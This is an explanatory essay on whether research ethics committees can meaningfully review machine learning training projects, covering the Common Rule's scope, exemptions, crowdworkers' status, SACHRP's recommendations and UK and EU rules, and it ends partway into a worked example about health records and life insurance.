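# Can research ethics committees meaningfully review machine learning training projects?

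## What ethics committees do and what a training project involves

A research ethics committee must approve research on people before it starts. Its members read the study plan, weigh the risks to the people in the study, and then approve it, ask for changes or refuse it. In the United States such a committee is called an institutional review board (IRB), while British universities usually call it a research ethics committee. Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program, called the model, takes its behaviour from a large number of examples instead of rules written by a programmer. The examples are often population data, meaning records such as hospital notes, tax registers or posts on public websites that cover a large part of a population and were gathered for another purpose. The people in these records have usually never met the researchers, and many of the people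 whom the finished model might harm are not in the records at all. It is therefore not obvious that a committee designed for medical experiments can usefully review such a project.

### Why the committees exist

*Ethics review of big data research* (Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues, 2021) dates the first committees to the 1950s and 1960s. In the United States, they became a legal requirement after the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. The Public Health Service began the study in 1932 with the Tuskegee Institute, to record the course of untreated syphilis in Black men. It enrolled 399 men with the disease and 201 without, according to the CDC's *The Untreated Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*. The researchers did not obtain informed consent. They told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local term for several ailments, and did not offer them penicillin even after it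 became the treatment of choice in 1943. The study ended only in 1972, after the Associated Press reported on it and an advisory panel judged it "ethically unjustified".

Congress passed the National Research Act in 1974. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study of how ethics committees cope with AI, research on human subjects then needed an IRB's approval if the federal health department funded it. In 1991 the government extended this requirement to federally funded research in general through a regulation known as the Common Rule. British committees worked informally in the National Health Service from about 1966 and gained formal status in 1991.

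The 1974 act also created a national commission to identify the principles behind such review. Its answer, the Belmont Report of 18 April 1979, is still the usual starting point, and the full text is in HHS's *Read the Belmont Report*, a page of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The commission named three principles and tied each to a practical requirement:

- Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those who cannot. In practice it calls for informed consent, which the commission broke down into information, comprehension and voluntariness.
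- Beneficence means doing no harm, and making possible benefits as large and possible harms as small as one can. Its practical side is a systematic assessment of risks and benefits.
- Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who enjoys its fruits, and it requires a fair selection of subjects. Tuskegee was one of the commission's own examples, since the researchers had used poor, rural men to study a disease by no means confined to them.

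The commission knew that research can also endanger families and society at large, but it held that risks to the immediate subject would normally carry special weight. In a footnote, it declined to set any policy for "social experimentation" because it thought the problems might differ substantially from those of medical and behavioural studies, and it left the matter to a successor body. The Ada Lovelace Institute's researchers point out that Belmont and the other classic codes assume a clear relationship between a researcher and a subject. A person whose data is one row in a table of ten million has no such relationship with any researcher.

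### Who sits on a committee and how a review runs

The Common Rule, as given in HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires an IRB to have at least five members from varying backgrounds. They must include at least one member with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflict of interest must stay out of the review. The board may invite outside specialists, but they cannot vote. British committees tend to be larger. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Health Research Authority recommends 18 members and the Economic and Social Research Council at least seven, and members generally serve without pay.

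A review begins with an application in which the researcher describes the study's aim, its procedures, the risks to participants and how those risks will be reduced. Committee members can question this account and ask for more detail, but they seldom have another source of information, so they may well miss a risk that the applicant has not noticed.

Next, someone must decide whether the project involves human subjects in the legal sense, roughly living people whom the researcher deals with directly or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. If it does, it goes down one of three tracks, which the University of Minnesota's *IRB Performance & Metrics* describes for that university's own board. Staff of the research protection office handle exempt studies, which fall into categories that the rules free from full committee review. At least one committee member reviews expedited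 studies, which pose no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than people face in daily life or in a routine examination. Only studies with more than minimal risk go to a meeting of the full board.

Ethics committees do not ordinarily convene the full board to debate each project, and at some institutions few studies reach that stage. *IRB Data for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), reports that 61% of reviews were exempt, 27% were expedited and 2% went before the full board. The remainder included withdrawn applications and projects that did not count as research on human subjects. Students led more than half of the campus's 672 active studies, and a teaching hospital would probably send far more studies to the full board.

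To approve a study, an IRB must find that risks to subjects are minimised and are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge, and that subjects are selected equitably. It also checks consent, privacy and, where appropriate, the monitoring of data for safety. It is not supposed to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. At a full meeting, a majority of the members present must vote in favour. A single expedited reviewer can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it. The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. Federally supported research that is not exempt may not start until the institution has certified the board's approval.

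On paper, oversight continues after approval. Researchers must report planned changes and unexpected problems, and the board may suspend or end its approval if they break its conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. If a study went to the full board, the board reviews it again at least once a year. This yearly review ends once only data analysis remains, unless the board decides otherwise, and fitting a model to existing records would seem to be data analysis throughout. British universities often require less. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a single assessment before the work begins, with no further checks required after approval. The American rules may also loosen, since HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a possible revision of the Common Rule with wider exemptions for certain low-risk research.

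### The stages of a training project

Suppose a group of hospitals wants a model that uses a patient's record to estimate the chance of kidney failure within two days. The team first collects several years of records from a million patients. It then cleans the data by removing duplicates and obvious errors, deciding what to do about missing values, and stripping out names and addresses. The data are then de-identified, although someone may still be able to recognise a patient by linking the record to another source.

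Each example also needs a label, the right answer that the model should learn to give. Here the label comes from the patient's later record, which shows whether their kidneys failed. In many other projects, paid workers provide the labels. They outline tumours on scans, rank a chatbot's answers, or read violent and abusive text and mark it so that a model can learn to avoid it.

Fitting comes next. A model is a mathematical function f with adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. For patient i, the function takes the record xᵢ and returns a prediction, and a loss function measures how far that prediction lies from the true answer yᵢ. A computer adjusts θ in many small steps so as to make the average loss over all n patients as low as it can:

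(1/n) × Σ loss(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

This formula has two consequences that matter for ethics review. First, each patient contributes one term out of a million, so leaving one patient out would normally change the model very little. The main risks to a patient are that someone sees or leaks the record, or that the model memorises a passage from it and later reproduces it. Second, a low average error can hide a high error rate in a small group. If a minority makes up 2% of the patients and the model is wrong about 30% of them but only 5% of everyone else, the overall error rate is still only 5.5%.

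The team then tests the model on records it kept out of the fitting, and may or may not break the results down by group. The hospitals then release the model, which may mean building it into their own software, selling access to it, or publishing the parameters for anyone to download. Other people can then retrain it on new data or use it for a purpose the team never had in mind, such as pricing insurance. Downstream use is anything that anyone does with the model after the project that produced it. Downstream use can begin soon after the research. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that the first commercial text-to-image products appeared less than a year after the initial research of 2020 and 2021.

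The project affects three groups of people. Patients whose records go into the model face what Ferretti and colleagues call informational harm, such as a breach of privacy, rather than the physical injury that committees first set out to prevent. Workers who label examples face low pay, monotony or, with abusive material, distress. People the model is later used to judge or influence may lose a loan, a job or timely treatment because of its output, or may act on its bad advice. Some of this harm is group harm, which falls on people because they belong to a group that the model describes, whether or not their own data went into it. Before the work begins, a committee can, with effort, list the patients and labellers, but it can't list the people on whom the model will be used five years later.

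### Five tests of meaningful review

No regulation defines meaningful review, so the following sections use a working standard with five tests: reach, competence, timing, authority and follow-up.

Reach concerns whether a project must come before a committee at all, and whether the committee considers the people at risk. A company needs approval before it can test a new blood-pressure pill on volunteers, but a team that downloads a public collection of photographs to train a face-recognition model may never apply for it. Ferretti and colleagues use "purview weaknesses" for cases where data projects escape review in this way, and "functional weaknesses" for cases where the committee sees the project but is poorly equipped to judge it.

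Much of that second problem is about competence, because members have to understand the work well enough to find a danger the applicant has missed. In a drug trial, a pharmacologist on the committee can see that the starting dose is too high. With a model, someone has to notice that the de-identified records would still identify patients, or that the test results combine a small group with everyone else.

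Review is well timed when the relevant facts can be known and the plan can still change. Animal studies and earlier trials give a committee some estimate of a drug's dangers before the next volunteer takes it. A large model's abilities and faults may become clear only after training, when the team has already collected the data and spent the money. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, compared IRBs with a rule, introduced in 2020 by the leading machine learning conference NeurIPS, that required authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. IRBs review research early but focus on direct effects on human subjects, while the NeurIPS rule covered broader effects but applied only after the research was complete.

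A committee has authority if it can change a project or stop it. When an IRB refuses a drug trial, the hospital's management cannot let the trial go ahead anyway. A company's internal panel lacks this authority if executives can release a model over its objections, even when the panel has identified exactly what is wrong with the model.

Follow-up is oversight after the approval. Doctors in a drug trial report serious reactions, and the committee can suspend the trial because of them. A clinic that buys the kidney model two years later, or a stranger who retrains it, ordinarily doesn't have to report anything to the original committee.

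A committee can do well for one group and badly for another. It may insist on strong protection for patients' records but never ask about the labellers' contracts or the people the model will sort. Each test therefore has to be applied to each group separately.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Legal texts establish what a committee must, may and may not do, but not what its members do in practice. Interviews and surveys come closer to showing this, though their samples are often small and consist of people who already care about the subject. For *Looking before we leap*, the Ada Lovelace Institute held workshops with 42 members of AI and data science research institutions and interviewed eight experts. That is enough people to learn which difficulties such people meet, but too few to tell how common those difficulties are.

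Committees' own statistics mostly measure speed and paperwork. UCCS reports an average of 12 business days for exempt and expedited reviews and no incidents of non-compliance, but both figures could be the same even if the reviews had protected no one. Records of particular projects can show what a committee knew and did, but they tend to become public because something went wrong, so they overstate the share of failures. Trials of new kinds of review let researchers compare research plans before and after the review. A better plan is worth having, but it does not prove that fewer people were harmed.

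There is no measure of how well ordinary review works. Prunkl and colleagues found a large literature on IRBs in which critics complain of bureaucracy and widely varying decisions, while surveys suggest that people generally see the boards as useful and necessary. Federal inspections could add little evidence, since GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that HHS oversees about 2,300 IRBs in the United States and that one of its agencies aims to make only three or four routine inspections a year. The same audit, quoted in University of Pennsylvania's *The Problem*, concluded that the two federal overseers had not assessed how effective the boards are. Critics who say that committees do worse with models than with drug trials are therefore comparing them with a record that those overseers had not measured.

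## What the rules say about whose data counts

Whether an ethics committee must review a training project depends mainly on who funds it and whether the law treats the people in the data as human subjects. In the United States, the Common Rule sets both tests. Many training projects fall outside the rule on one test or the other, and most of the rest qualify for lighter forms of review.

### Whom the Common Rule binds

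The rule, as HHS publishes it, applies to human subjects research that a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise brings under the rule. A university laboratory with a federal grant therefore has to follow it. An institution can also agree to follow the rule, as *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) points out. A company that trains a model with its own money, on data it already holds, usually hasn't taken federal support for the work or agreed to follow the rule.

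The main exception is medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own rules on ethics review for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. COGR, an association of research universities, describes these rules as largely aligned with the Common Rule. They do not cover a firm that trains a chatbot. During the last revision of the Common Rule, which ended in 2017, the government considered covering clinical trials without federal funding but dropped the idea, according to UNC Research's *Final (Revised) Common Rule*. The change would have made little difference to machine learning, because a clinical trial under the rule must assign people to a treatment or some other intervention, and fitting a model to old records does not.

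### The four questions

For a project within the rule's scope, the institution has to work through four questions.

1. Is it research? The rule means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". It leaves out journalism, public health surveillance and some work for criminal justice and national security.
2. Is there a human subject? There is one if the investigator obtains information about a living person by intervening or interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyses it. There is also one if the investigator obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information about a living person, even without any contact.
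3. Does an exemption apply? For secondary research, which reuses information gathered for another purpose, any one of four conditions is enough. The information is publicly available. Or the investigator records it so that nobody can readily tell who the people are, does not contact them and does not re-identify them. Or the federal health privacy rules, known as HIPAA, already regulate the use. Or a federal agency is reusing its own data under certain privacy statutes.
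4. If no exemption applies, may the committee waive consent? It may if the risk is minimal, the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. If the data are identifiable, the research must also be impracticable with data in any other form. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterwards.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) still described the main waiver conditions as current law in April 2026.

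Much depends on how the rule defines "private" and "identifiable." Information is private if it concerns behaviour that a person can reasonably expect nobody to observe or record, or if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public. The rule's example is a medical record. Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or could readily find out, whose it is. It does not matter whether someone else could identify the person by combining the information with other databases. OHRP (2018), the HHS office that oversees the rule, has separate guidance on coded records, in which a code replaces the name.

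The exemption for secondary research has no limit on the number of people and does not depend on how sensitive the information is. It can cover children's records. Institutions commonly let staff decide whether a study is exempt, as the University of Minnesota does. Kaushik and colleagues write that only an IRB can certify a study as exempt, but the passage they cite gives IRBs authority over exempt research only where an exemption requires a "limited" review. The exemption for secondary research does not require one.

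The waiver rules also give hospitals an odd incentive not to ask patients for "broad consent", a general permission for future research with their identifiable data. If a patient is asked and refuses, no IRB can later waive consent for that patient's data, whereas a hospital that never asks can still seek a waiver for everyone.

### Five projects

Suppose a university team with a federal grant trains a language model on several billion scraped web pages and never contacts the people who wrote them. Most of the text is probably not private in the rule's sense, because people who post on an open forum can hardly expect nobody to read it. Some of it is private, such as a medical record that a hacker has put online, because the patient gave that information to a doctor and expected it to go no further. But the exemption covers identifiable private information that is publicly available, and the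 record is now on the open web. The rule does not define "publicly available" and makes no exception for material posted without permission, so the team probably wouldn't need a committee's approval. That might change if the team used the model to work out which forum users have a particular illness. Generating identifiable private information about people also makes them human subjects, and a fact that the project inferred was arguably never publicly available.

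The kidney model is trained on de-identified hospital records. If the hospitals remove the identifiers before the team receives anything, and the team cannot readily restore them, the research involves no human subjects and needs no exemption. If the team opens the full records and copies out the data without identifiers, the research involves human subjects but is exempt. In either case, the Common Rule does not require anyone to ask the patients for permission.

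If the team wants the doctors' free-text notes with the names still in them, the review it needs depends on where it works. Hospital researchers who train the model in-house are generally subject to HIPAA, so the project is exempt from the Common Rule. But under HIPAA, a hospital that wants to use identifiable records for research generally needs either the patients' authorisation or a waiver from an IRB or a privacy board. A committee may therefore still see the project, but would rule only on privacy. If the notes go to a university laboratory that HIPAA does not cover, probably none of the exemptions fits and an IRB has to review the work. The IRB would probably find the risk minimal and waive consent, but the team must first show that it could not practicably use notes with the names removed. A reviewer who knows the available de-identification software could challenge that claim.

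Whether training a model on users' conversations needs IRB review can depend on who funds it, even when the data, the training and the risk to users are the same. A company's logs of these conversations may contain names, health worries and family quarrels, which makes them identifiable private information. If the company trains a model on them with its own money, the Common Rule does not apply and no IRB has to approve the project. A university that did the same with a federal grant and left the identifiers in would need IRB review. The IRB might even find a waiver of consent hard to justify, because it is easy to ask users who log in every day.

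Paid raters are the hardest case. A team hires crowdworkers, who do small tasks through an online platform, to compare pairs of chatbot answers, and trains a model on their choices. The team interacts with living people and uses what they produce. But its purpose is to improve the chatbot, and it is not obvious that a worker who prefers one answer over another has given any information about herself.

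### Crowdworkers and the split study

Kaushik and colleagues classify workers as human subjects when the information that researchers analyse is *about* the workers, but not when it merely comes *from* them. In one experiment they discuss, researchers paid a group of workers $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage. A second group received the same base pay and another $0.15 for each question that fooled a model. The researchers then compared the two groups' questions, so the analysis was about the workers' behaviour and the workers were human subjects. When workers mark the nouns and verbs in a text so that a model can learn grammar, the resulting knowledge is about language, and Kaushik and colleagues would class the workers as extra members of the research team.

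Their argument starts from the premise that a task should fall into the same category whoever performs it. Researchers often label small datasets themselves, so either both the researcher and the crowdworker are subjects, or neither is. Nobody thinks that a researcher who labels her own data is experimenting on herself. If providing information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, every laboratory assistant who reports a measurement to a colleague would be one.

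Not all IRBs read the rule this way. Kaushik and colleagues quote Whittier College's board, which says interviews about things, products or policies may not count as human subjects research. Loyola University's board applies the term to any project that will publish data gathered through interaction with participants. So a project that collects ratings could need approval at Loyola but not at Whittier.

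The loophole appears when researchers divide a study in two. Suppose one team collects text from crowdworkers, replaces their names with anonymous identifiers, trains a model and releases the dataset. On the narrow reading, it needs no review because it has analysed nothing about the workers. Another team then uses the dataset to study how the workers differ. It needs no review either, because it has not interacted with the workers and holds no identifiable information. A single team that did both would have needed review. This has happened. Several groups released language datasets with anonymised worker identifiers, and in 2019 Geva and colleagues used such datasets to show that models trained on some workers' examples did not generalise to other workers' examples. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a text.

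A team can do the same thing alone by filing two protocols, one to collect everything and analyse only the material that comes from the workers, and another to analyse the anonymised remainder. Anonymisation protects the workers from later misuse of their data, but how the researchers treated them escapes review. That treatment matters more for some tasks than for others. In one project, for example, workers had to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers also classified the offensive language in what people wrote.

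Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the definition. A team that interacts with people and publishes data that could answer questions about them would then need approval at the start. The change would not affect a team that keeps the data to itself, so they also want IRBs to judge related studies together as a portfolio. They acknowledge the difficulty that machine learning researchers often think of their questions only after they have the data. For workers who are not subjects, they look to employment law and workplace safety rules. Even under the proposed wording, many rating projects would probably be exempt, since the rule exempts brief, harmless tasks that adults agree to. The exemption does not apply if the investigator has reason to think people will find the task offensive or embarrassing, so it would be harder to claim for work with abusive text.

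None of this shows how often researchers use the loophole, or whether any of them meant to avoid review. In the one relevant count, which Kaushik and colleagues cite, Shmueli and colleagues found that only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers at the top language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020 described an IRB's review or an exemption. Some of the other teams may have had approval without reporting it, and on the narrow reading many did not need it.

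### What the federal advisers concluded in 2022

The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP) was a panel of outside experts who advised the US health secretary on these rules. On 21 July 2022, it approved a text on AI, which HHS published. The committee concluded that current AI research was benefiting from exemptions not designed for it, and that much of that research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective" of the people involved.

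The committee reached this view by following the rule's own steps. A study needs review only if its data are not public, the investigator can readily identify the people in them, and no other privacy regime such as HIPAA applies. Even then, the study would probably count as minimal risk, because data collection and use are now part of everyday life. It could then get expedited review by a single reviewer and would very likely receive a waiver of consent. The remaining protections would mostly be fair selection of subjects and privacy safeguards, since SACHRP expected most IRBs to regard harm to groups as beyond their remit. Because the rule measures risk against the risks of daily life, people have less protection from tracking by researchers as tracking by companies becomes more common.

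SACHRP argued that identifiability belonged to a time when researchers analysed each dataset by itself, before electronic health records and routine genome sequencing. Anyone who combines datasets may now learn things that people never knowingly disclosed. The committee wondered whether researchers could in effect build "virtual subjects", detailed enough to study like real people but not covered by the same protections. It asked the health secretary to consider whether identifiability was still a useful boundary.

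SACHRP had similar doubts about "public" data. People increasingly have to share information on social media or pay by card to take part in ordinary life, and they may not have meant that information for researchers. SACHRP wanted a more precise definition of public and private that took account of this, but did not supply one.

In October the committee approved a revised text, SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), which went further on several points. Some people had argued that gathering data only to train or validate an algorithm is not research, because it produces no general knowledge. SACHRP accepted this for an algorithm that its makers will apply only to the original dataset. It held that a tool meant for other people or future data is like a new diagnostic test and should have the same degree of regulatory oversight.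 It also observed that patients must let a hospital collect their information to get care, so they have no real choice about whether their de-identified records later enter research. The Common Rule had required federal agencies to re-examine the meaning of identifiability within a year and at least every four years after that, and SACHRP considered the re-examination overdue.

The October text also addressed the word "about". If a researcher scrapes photographs to study human faces in general, one could argue that the photographs are not about the people in them, and so those people are not subjects. SACHRP rejected this kind of test, saying that it was never the regulation's intent and would make exemption decisions needlessly complicated. Kaushik and colleagues base their whole analysis of crowdworkers on a very similar test. The two positions may be compatible, since SACHRP was discussing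 identifiable private information and Kaushik and colleagues interaction with paid workers. But the word appears only once in the definition and applies to both situations, so an IRB that accepted both positions would have to read it in two ways.

SACHRP's members knew the regulations well, and anyone can check their reading against the text. But they gave no count of projects, so their phrase "much AI research" is an expert judgement, not a measurement. Their recommendations were only advice, and SACHRP (2022) carried a notice that its documents did not represent the official views of HHS.

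### The case for the exemptions

SACHRP conceded that the existing approach was "not necessarily wrong". In its October text, it said exemptions are meant to balance the common good of new knowledge against limits on the subjects' autonomy. There is a reasonable case for them.

One reason is that the risk to each person is usually small. The kidney model depends on patterns across a million patients, not on whether a particular patient drinks too much. Consent is also hard to get on that scale. Many patients will have moved or died, and those who reply may differ from those who do not. A strict consent rule could therefore make a tool that might save lives less accurate for the patients missing from its data.

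The committees' workload also matters. When HHS proposed its last major revision in 2015, it complained, in a passage BioEdge quotes, that "cumbersome and outdated regulatory standards overwhelm and distract" institutions, IRBs and investigators from real risks. An IRB that spends an evening on forty registry studies has less time for a drug trial. Most reviews at UCCS were already of exempt studies, and discussing each one in full would be too much work for a board of part-time members.

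These are good arguments against sending every data project to a full board, but they are weaker as arguments for no review at all, because the Common Rule already contains an intermediate option. If a survey records sensitive answers in identifiable form, the study can still be exempt, but an IRB member must first check that the privacy protections are adequate. The rule requires no such check for secondary research on identifiable public data, however many people it covers. The workload argument is also much weaker for the largest datasets, since few projects use the records of millions of people and a short privacy review of each project would probably add little work. The low-risk argument assumes that the team keeps the data secure and that the model does not reproduce what it has memorised, but the exemption does not require anyone outside the team to verify either assumption.

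### What followed in Washington

SACHRP did not last long enough to press its recommendations. It was dissolved in 2025, and its members formed a successor group.

Federal activity on AI since 2022 appears to have been mainly discussion. OHRP held a workshop on 19 September 2024 that *The Evolving Landscape of Human Research with AI* (Azar, 2024) describes as a platform for open dialogue on the ethics and governance of AI in human research. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, considered ethical guidelines for research on "pervasive data", which includes text, images, purchases and search histories. Imaging Technology News (2025) reported that PRIM&R, a nonprofit association for research ethics, had called for clear guidelines in response. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (Resnik, Hosseini and Cobb) urged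 OHRP and other agencies to write guidance for investigators and IRBs. OHRP's newsletter for April and May 2026, on the HHS website, covers training courses, incident reports and a new form, but not AI. A newsletter is weak evidence, but this one gives no sign that guidance on AI training projects was close.

The department's planned revision of the rule points towards less review. The agenda entry for the revision, quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026), a newsletter article hostile to the plan, says it will "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities" and reduce the burden on investigators and IRBs. This could strengthen review of very large training projects if HHS came to regard any of them as high-risk, but almost none would qualify under the present definitions. As of September 2026, HHS had not published the proposal,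 so nobody outside the department could tell how it would treat secondary data.

### Britain and the European Union

British rules on health data treat de-identified records much as American rules do. Under the governance arrangements for NHS ethics committees, research limited to information already collected does not normally need committee review if the researchers cannot identify the patients. But to use identifiable, confidential patient records without consent in England and Wales, a team generally has to apply for permission under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, a specialist body, advises on the application, and an ethics committee must also give the project a favourable opinion. This is much more review than in the United States, where a single expedited reviewer might handle the same notes. Universities set their own policies for other research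 and can ask to see projects that use public data.

The larger difference lies in data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, of which Britain has kept its own version, covers companies as well as universities, whether or not they receive public funding. Data are personal if someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, which is a broader test than whether one investigator can readily identify them. The law still covers information that has been published. The scraped web pages, the identifiable notes, the users' logs and any ratings linked to a worker's account would therefore all count as personal data. But the regulation does not require review by an ethics committee. The organisation must have a legal basis for using the data and must assess the impact if the risk is high, and it ordinarily writes that assessment itself. Member states largely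 decide whether a project that only reuses data also needs ethics review, although the EU checks the ethics of projects it funds.

*Aligning U.S. IRBs with Emerging EU AI Research Standards* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a forum under the European Commission released the third version of its guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research. The guidelines are not binding, but they influence universities and funders.

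The EU has added a separate approval step for health records. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, lists the purposes for which organisations may reuse health data, including training, testing and evaluating algorithms. A company or university that wants the data for this must apply to a health data access body, a national authority that acts as a data access committee. If the body grants a permit, the applicant works with the data in a secure computing environment and may take out only results that do not identify anyone. The applicant gets anonymised data, or data with names replaced by codes if the purpose requires more detail. Patients can opt out, with some exceptions. The regulation forbids some uses, such as setting a person's insurance premium or deciding on a job offer.

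The kidney model would therefore need a permit in Europe, although the Common Rule in America does not cover it because its records are de-identified. A private company would need the same permit as a university. An ethics committee takes part only if national law requires an ethical assessment, so two countries may treat the same project differently. Most of the rules on reuse do not apply until March 2029.

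## What the rules say about harm from later uses of a model

Even when a training project comes before an IRB, the Common Rule limits what the board may weigh. When it assesses risk under section 46.111(a)(2), the board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" from the study. The rule's only example is the possible effect of research on public policy. Many of the people a model may harm encounter it only after its release. If the model's later use counts as a long-range effect of this kind, the board should leave harm to those people out of its risk assessment.

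### Where the clause came from

The clause goes back to the National Commission, which wrote the Belmont Report. In its recommendations on IRBs, the commission said that boards should weigh only the risks and benefits of the research itself (National Commission, 1978). For instance, if patients would have received a treatment whether or not they joined a study, the dangers of that treatment were not a risk of the study. The commission also said that boards should not consider the long-range effects of new knowledge, such as the influence research might have on public policy towards part of the population. But it added that an institution could consider such effects when deciding whether it wanted the research done there, and that the IRB could advise the institution on them.

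HHS (1981) kept the exclusion in its regulations but not the passage about advising the institution. It explained that public comments had shown confusion about weighing risks and benefits, and that boards should disregard the long-range effects of research on public policy. The rule is broader than this explanation, since it covers the effects of applying knowledge in general.

Neither passage gives a reason for the exclusion. In *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm*, Doerr and Meeder (2022) suggest that researchers feared IRBs would block vital research out of concern for the public good. They quote Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission, who said that strengthening the principle of justice risked making "a community good" the justification for research. The quotation supports their suggestion only weakly, because Jonsen was not discussing the clause. He also seems to have worried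 that people would use benefits to society to justify research on individuals, not that they would stop research because it might harm society.

### Narrow and wide readings

SACHRP's *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022) takes the narrow reading, under which the clause excludes only remote and speculative effects and an IRB may still consider direct harm to people outside the study. Non-subjects are people a study puts at risk who do not meet the legal definition of a human subject, such as a partner whom a volunteer might infect. SACHRP conceded that the regulations hardly mention them, though researchers must report unexpected problems that involve risks to subjects "or others", and a separate part of the rules protects fetuses. The committee's case was mainly ethical. It pointed out that the government had compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren who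 probably caught syphilis from the men in the Tuskegee study.

SACHRP used "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm follows from the research, to decide which harms an IRB should consider. In one of its examples, researchers study aggression in the younger brothers of juvenile offenders. Publication could stigmatise the families of other young offenders, and an IRB should consider that harm. The findings might also lead a government to put such families under surveillance. An IRB should leave that harm out, even if it is foreseeable, because it depends on later decisions by other people. SACHRP also wanted IRBs to consider risks to non-subjects only when those risks are greater than minimal.

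The line is hard to apply to insurance. SACHRP's examples of risk to non-subjects include a study of a dementia gene, because relatives might face discrimination when they apply for life or long-term care insurance. Later, SACHRP says that if a study of adolescent suicides led to families being denied life insurance, that harm would be causally remote. A genetic finding may bear more directly on a relative's own risk of disease, but SACHRP does not explain the difference.

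The wide reading excludes nearly all harm from the use of a model. Elisa Hurley, then executive director of PRIM&R, adopted it in PRIM&R's *AI and the “downstream” risks of research*, although she disliked the result. She thought the rules did not let an IRB count biased outputs, or careless and unscrupulous uses of a model, among the risks. Four months after its paper on non-subjects, SACHRP expected most IRBs to take this view of harm to groups.

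Doerr and Meeder describe a further disagreement over the words "should not". Some research ethics professionals treat them as an absolute ban on considering long-range effects. Others think "should not" is weaker than "cannot", and that a board may sometimes consider such effects. Doerr and Meeder base this account on their own experience, conversations with colleagues and disputes they saw at conferences. They acknowledge that little is known about what IRBs do, and recommend a survey. In December 2025, Rahimzadeh, Jaffe and Spector-Bagdady still warned in *Institutional Review Board Approval*, a chapter of an online textbook on clinical trials, that different IRBs might interpret the exclusion differently.

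The phrase "knowledge gained" leaves room for another argument. A trained model is a working tool that a hospital or insurer can use on the day of its release, whereas a finding about juvenile crime affects families only if someone turns it into a policy. One could therefore argue that publishing a model is part of the research, and that the model's immediate, intended use is neither long-range nor merely an application of knowledge. This reading fits SACHRP's view that a model meant for future patients resembles a new diagnostic test. But HHS has not endorsed the reading, and a cautious IRB would probably not rely on it.

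### Group harm has little standing in the rules

The Common Rule protects people as individuals, through consent, privacy and limits on risk. It has no general category of group harm, and its protections do little against a model that harms a whole group. Doerr and Meeder add that a model may sort people into groups they do not recognise or would not want to be associated with. It is hard for anyone to represent a group when its members do not know they belong to it.

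Native American tribes are an exception, because they are sovereign and may adapt the Common Rule for their own communities. Other groups have no such legal protection. In its text on AI, published by HHS, SACHRP cited the dispute over Arizona State University's genetic research on samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe as evidence that communities may value research differently from researchers. Canada's national policy on research ethics goes further than the American rule by recognising that some research carries risks for communities and societies as well as individuals.

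Even a generous reading of the clause would not affect a project that never reaches an IRB. SACHRP accepted that research on de-identified data can harm groups without being reviewed, and left the problem to sponsors, institutions, investigators and journal editors.

### Benefits to society count, but harms do not

Under federal regulations (eCFR), an IRB must weigh the risks to subjects against any benefits to them and "the importance of the knowledge that may reasonably be expected to result" before it approves a study. Knowledge is important largely because other people can use it, so possible benefits to future patients count in favour of a study, but possible harms to them do not count against it.

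The IRB asks whether the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge. This requires judgement, since these things can't simply be added up, but the comparison leaves out harm from later uses of the model. In a typical training project, the risks to subjects are small because the data are well protected, the people in the records get almost no benefit, and the knowledge may be important. Such a project will nearly always pass, even if later uses of the model could cause enormous harm.

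SACHRP objected that research may pose risks to everyone as well as benefit everyone, yet the regulations let boards consider only these wider benefits. It found the same imbalance in consent forms, which must describe foreseeable risks to the subject but benefits to the subject "or to others". The imbalance favors AI research more than most research because the most important harms of AI research fall on groups.

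The imbalance makes more sense if an IRB's job is only to decide whether researchers may expose particular people to risk. A healthy volunteer in a drug trial may gain nothing, so the value of the knowledge to others has to justify the risk. Harm to people outside the trial is a separate question that someone else could answer. SACHRP rejected this narrow view, at least for regulated research, which it regarded as a public enterprise whose private and public effects should both be weighed. Its complaint is persuasive if the IRB is the only body that will judge a project's ethics, but less so if a funder or regulator also examines the later uses.

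### A worked example: health records and life insurance

Suppose an American university with a federal grant obtains the identifiable records of 20 million people from a national health programme. None of the exemptions applies, so an IRB has to review the project. The team trains a model to estimate a person's chance of dying within a year, which doctors could use to plan care, and then publishes the model's parameters. Two years later, a life insurer asks applicants for their medical histories, runs them through the model and uses the results to set prices.

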